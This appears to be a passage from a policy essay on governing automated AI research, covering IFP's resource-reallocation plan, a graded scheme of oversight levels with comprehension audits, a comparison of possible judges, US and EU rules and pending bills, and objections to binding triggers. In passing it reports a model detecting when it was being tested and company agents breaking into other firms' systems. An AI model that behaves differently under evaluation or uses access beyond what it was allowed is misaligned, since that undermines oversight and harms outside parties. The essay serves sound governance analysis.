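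IFP would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that research. The company could use them to spread existing AI more widely, through customer services and new applications, or for research on safety and on society's defences against misuse. In one week in July, for example, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 per cent of its research computing. Moving another 24 percentage points from automated capabilities research would give safety five times as much.

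However, the resources a company moves may end up back in the research it had cut back. Income from customers can pay for more processors, which the company could later use for that research. Some safety work also improves capabilities, so a company could relabel a project as safety work and continue it. IFP has also not specified the thresholds, and in its plan exceeding one would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources, so a company could decide to change nothing.

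IFP intends the plan mainly as preparation and does not think today's automation justifies putting it into effect. It wants a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work out the thresholds, the required human oversight and the means of reallocation in advance. Its main argument for doing this now is that if automated research causes visible harm and nobody has a plan, frightened politicians may choose something much cruder, such as the ban on data centres that some have already proposed. IFP adds that under its version of pacing, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. That makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it will disappoint anyone who thinks the present pace is already too fast.

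### A graded scheme

A single scheme can combine these triggers and impose heavier duties as automation increases. The one below is an illustration, and nobody has adopted it or shown that its numbers are right. Any one of the findings listed for a level puts a company at that level, and the duties of the lower levels still apply.

| Level | Evidence | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI leads 20 per cent of research tasks, in a sample that people have rated | Quarterly reports to the board and outside evaluators; 17 random comprehension audits a quarter |
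| 2 | AI leads half of the tasks; or progress is 1.5 times as fast as the baseline; or one audit in ten fails | A safety case before each large training run; a 30-day wait before a new model does capabilities research; security against leading state hackers |
| 3 | AI chooses research directions or authorises high-stakes steps; or progress is twice as fast; or one audit in four fails | No new frontier run, and no capabilities research by the newest model, until an outside body accepts the safety case; the freed computing goes to safety or customers |

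Under these levels, Anthropic's published index of 26 per cent in August 2026 would have put the company at Level 1 if human raters had agreed with the models. In September it estimated that AI had sped up its progress by at least 1.5 times, which would have put it at Level 2 weeks before METR published anything. METR's whole interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is at or above Level 2. The argument over 1.9 and 2 would still have decided whether Anthropic had to stop, but most of the safeguards would already have been in force. The company would also have written safety cases and improved its security by then, so it would not have had to start from nothing at Level 3.

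The audit triggers would cause some false alarms. With 17 audits, two failures are enough to put the failure rate above one in ten. Even if only 5 per cent of all the work would fail an audit, the auditors would find at least two failures in about one of every five quarters. The company could carry out more audits before the heavier duties took effect, but a real problem might get worse in the meantime.

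Having three levels also gives a company three thresholds to dispute, and it might rewrite the top one as it approached it. Automation may not rise one level at a time, either. If a new model suddenly became good at choosing research directions, a company could go from Level 1 to Level 3 without having prepared a safety case. The people who set the levels would need some reason to expect time between reaching one level and the next, and an outside body would have to control changes to the top level.

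### Who judges the evidence?

The choice of judge affects every one of these designs, since a generous judge can pass a poor safety case or a failed audit. Five candidates compare as follows:

| Judge | Access | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Complete | None | Can stop a run immediately |
| A board committee | Whatever it asks for, if staff supply it | Partial | Can overrule managers |
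| Embedded outside evaluators | Similar to an employee's | Greater, but the company can end the arrangement | Can report, but not stop anything |
| Auditors under Illinois SB 315 | What the audit's scope allows | Greatest if the company can't choose them | Make findings for others to act on |
| EU regulators | Documents and model access on request | High | Can fine a company or restrict its model in the EU |

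A company's managers know the most and can act fastest, but they also have the strongest reason to continue. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but the testers had no power to delay the release.

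A board can overrule the managers. OpenAI's guidelines give the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company, access to safety cases. But the November policy states only that the committee "may" oversee decisions to move a model to the next stage, so outsiders can't tell how often it does. One of its members, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), speaking for himself, argues that developers should probably slow down now, while they build the security and governance they will need to slow down later. One expert on a committee can ask better questions, but a rule still has to specify what happens if he is outvoted.

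In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The commitments are voluntary, and the Indian Express editorial *Let AI safety catch up* suggests making them compulsory. Amodei wants a law that does this for every frontier company, modelled on bank supervision. Bank supervisors work closely with the banks they oversee, but unlike the new evaluators, they act for an authority with legal powers. METR's experience at Anthropic showed both the value of inside access and how much a company can withhold from the public. Neither company has promised to let evaluators test what its staff understand, although the evaluators would be well placed to do so.

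Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 have a legal footing that invited evaluators don't, but they can check internal deployment only as far as the law or the company's safety policy covers it. If the policy sets no limit on automated research, auditors could confirm that the company had fully complied without learning whether automation had gone too far. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to keep it as a client, so Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits stronger when the company can't pick the auditor.

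EU regulators have the greatest formal power of the five. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. But withdrawing a product in Europe does not stop a company from using the model for its own research in California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU's rules and California's, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An internal model that speeds up research without getting around oversight might therefore fall outside the framework.

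American state laws cover internal use more fully but require little disclosure about research. IFP notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks that cover internal models, but neither requires disclosures specific to automated research. IFP believes neither law would have forced OpenAI to reveal the July incident in which its agents broke into other companies' systems.

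Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report about an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This would make research automation itself a legal trigger, but only for reporting. Neither bill is law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to have a better chance of passing AI legislation after they take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

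Amodei's plan would give regulators the missing power to block training or internal use, as well as a release, if the risk was unacceptable. He would have a qualified agency set the capability thresholds, but he has not proposed any values for them. The agency would therefore face the same measurement problems as the companies, without their knowledge of the research. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that knowledge if the law let them report everything they found to the agency. The regulator could then decide whether to stop a training run without relying on the public version of a company's report.

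### The case against binding triggers

Delaying AI progress also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still argues for slowing down, because he thinks a careful developer can get most of the benefits while avoiding the worst risks. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, worries about overly broad rules. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he supports laws that stop companies from handing control of AI development to AI. But he fears that alarm about this specific danger will turn into hostility towards any use of AI to improve AI, which would harm medicine, economic growth and national security.

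His distinction counts against a trigger based only on pace. If people direct the research and understand it, a doubling in speed may bring mostly benefits. The distinction counts less against comprehension audits or a rule about who authorises training runs, since both concern whether people are really in control. However, some dangers come from speed itself. If AI designed new viruses faster than anyone could develop defences, that would be dangerous even if researchers understood every experiment.

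Waiting could also let rivals catch up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. If a 60-day wait delayed each new model by its full length, three waits would use up a six-month lead over a rival that didn't wait. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait. A national law would remove the disadvantage among American companies, but they would still be at a disadvantage against China. Amodei would combine the wait with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. IFP also wants to develop technology for checking whether other countries keep an agreement, which suggests that a reliable international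 trigger is still some way off.

Lawmakers can also fix thresholds too early, before anyone understands the risk. Bodkin and colleagues cite an AI researcher who thinks that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people fear. Once a number is in law, companies will organise their work around it, and legislators may take years to correct it. IFP is also wary of creating a regulator whose powers a government or a few large companies could abuse.

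These are good reasons not to write a figure such as twice the old pace permanently into a statute. They are weaker objections to duties that are less of a burden if they turn out to be unnecessary, such as keeping records, admitting evaluators or writing a safety case before a large run. An agency could start with those duties and use what it learned to set the thresholds for stopping, but the evidence may come too late. Others reject the gradual approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. They would still need to define that threshold in law, and someone would have to judge when a company was about to cross it.
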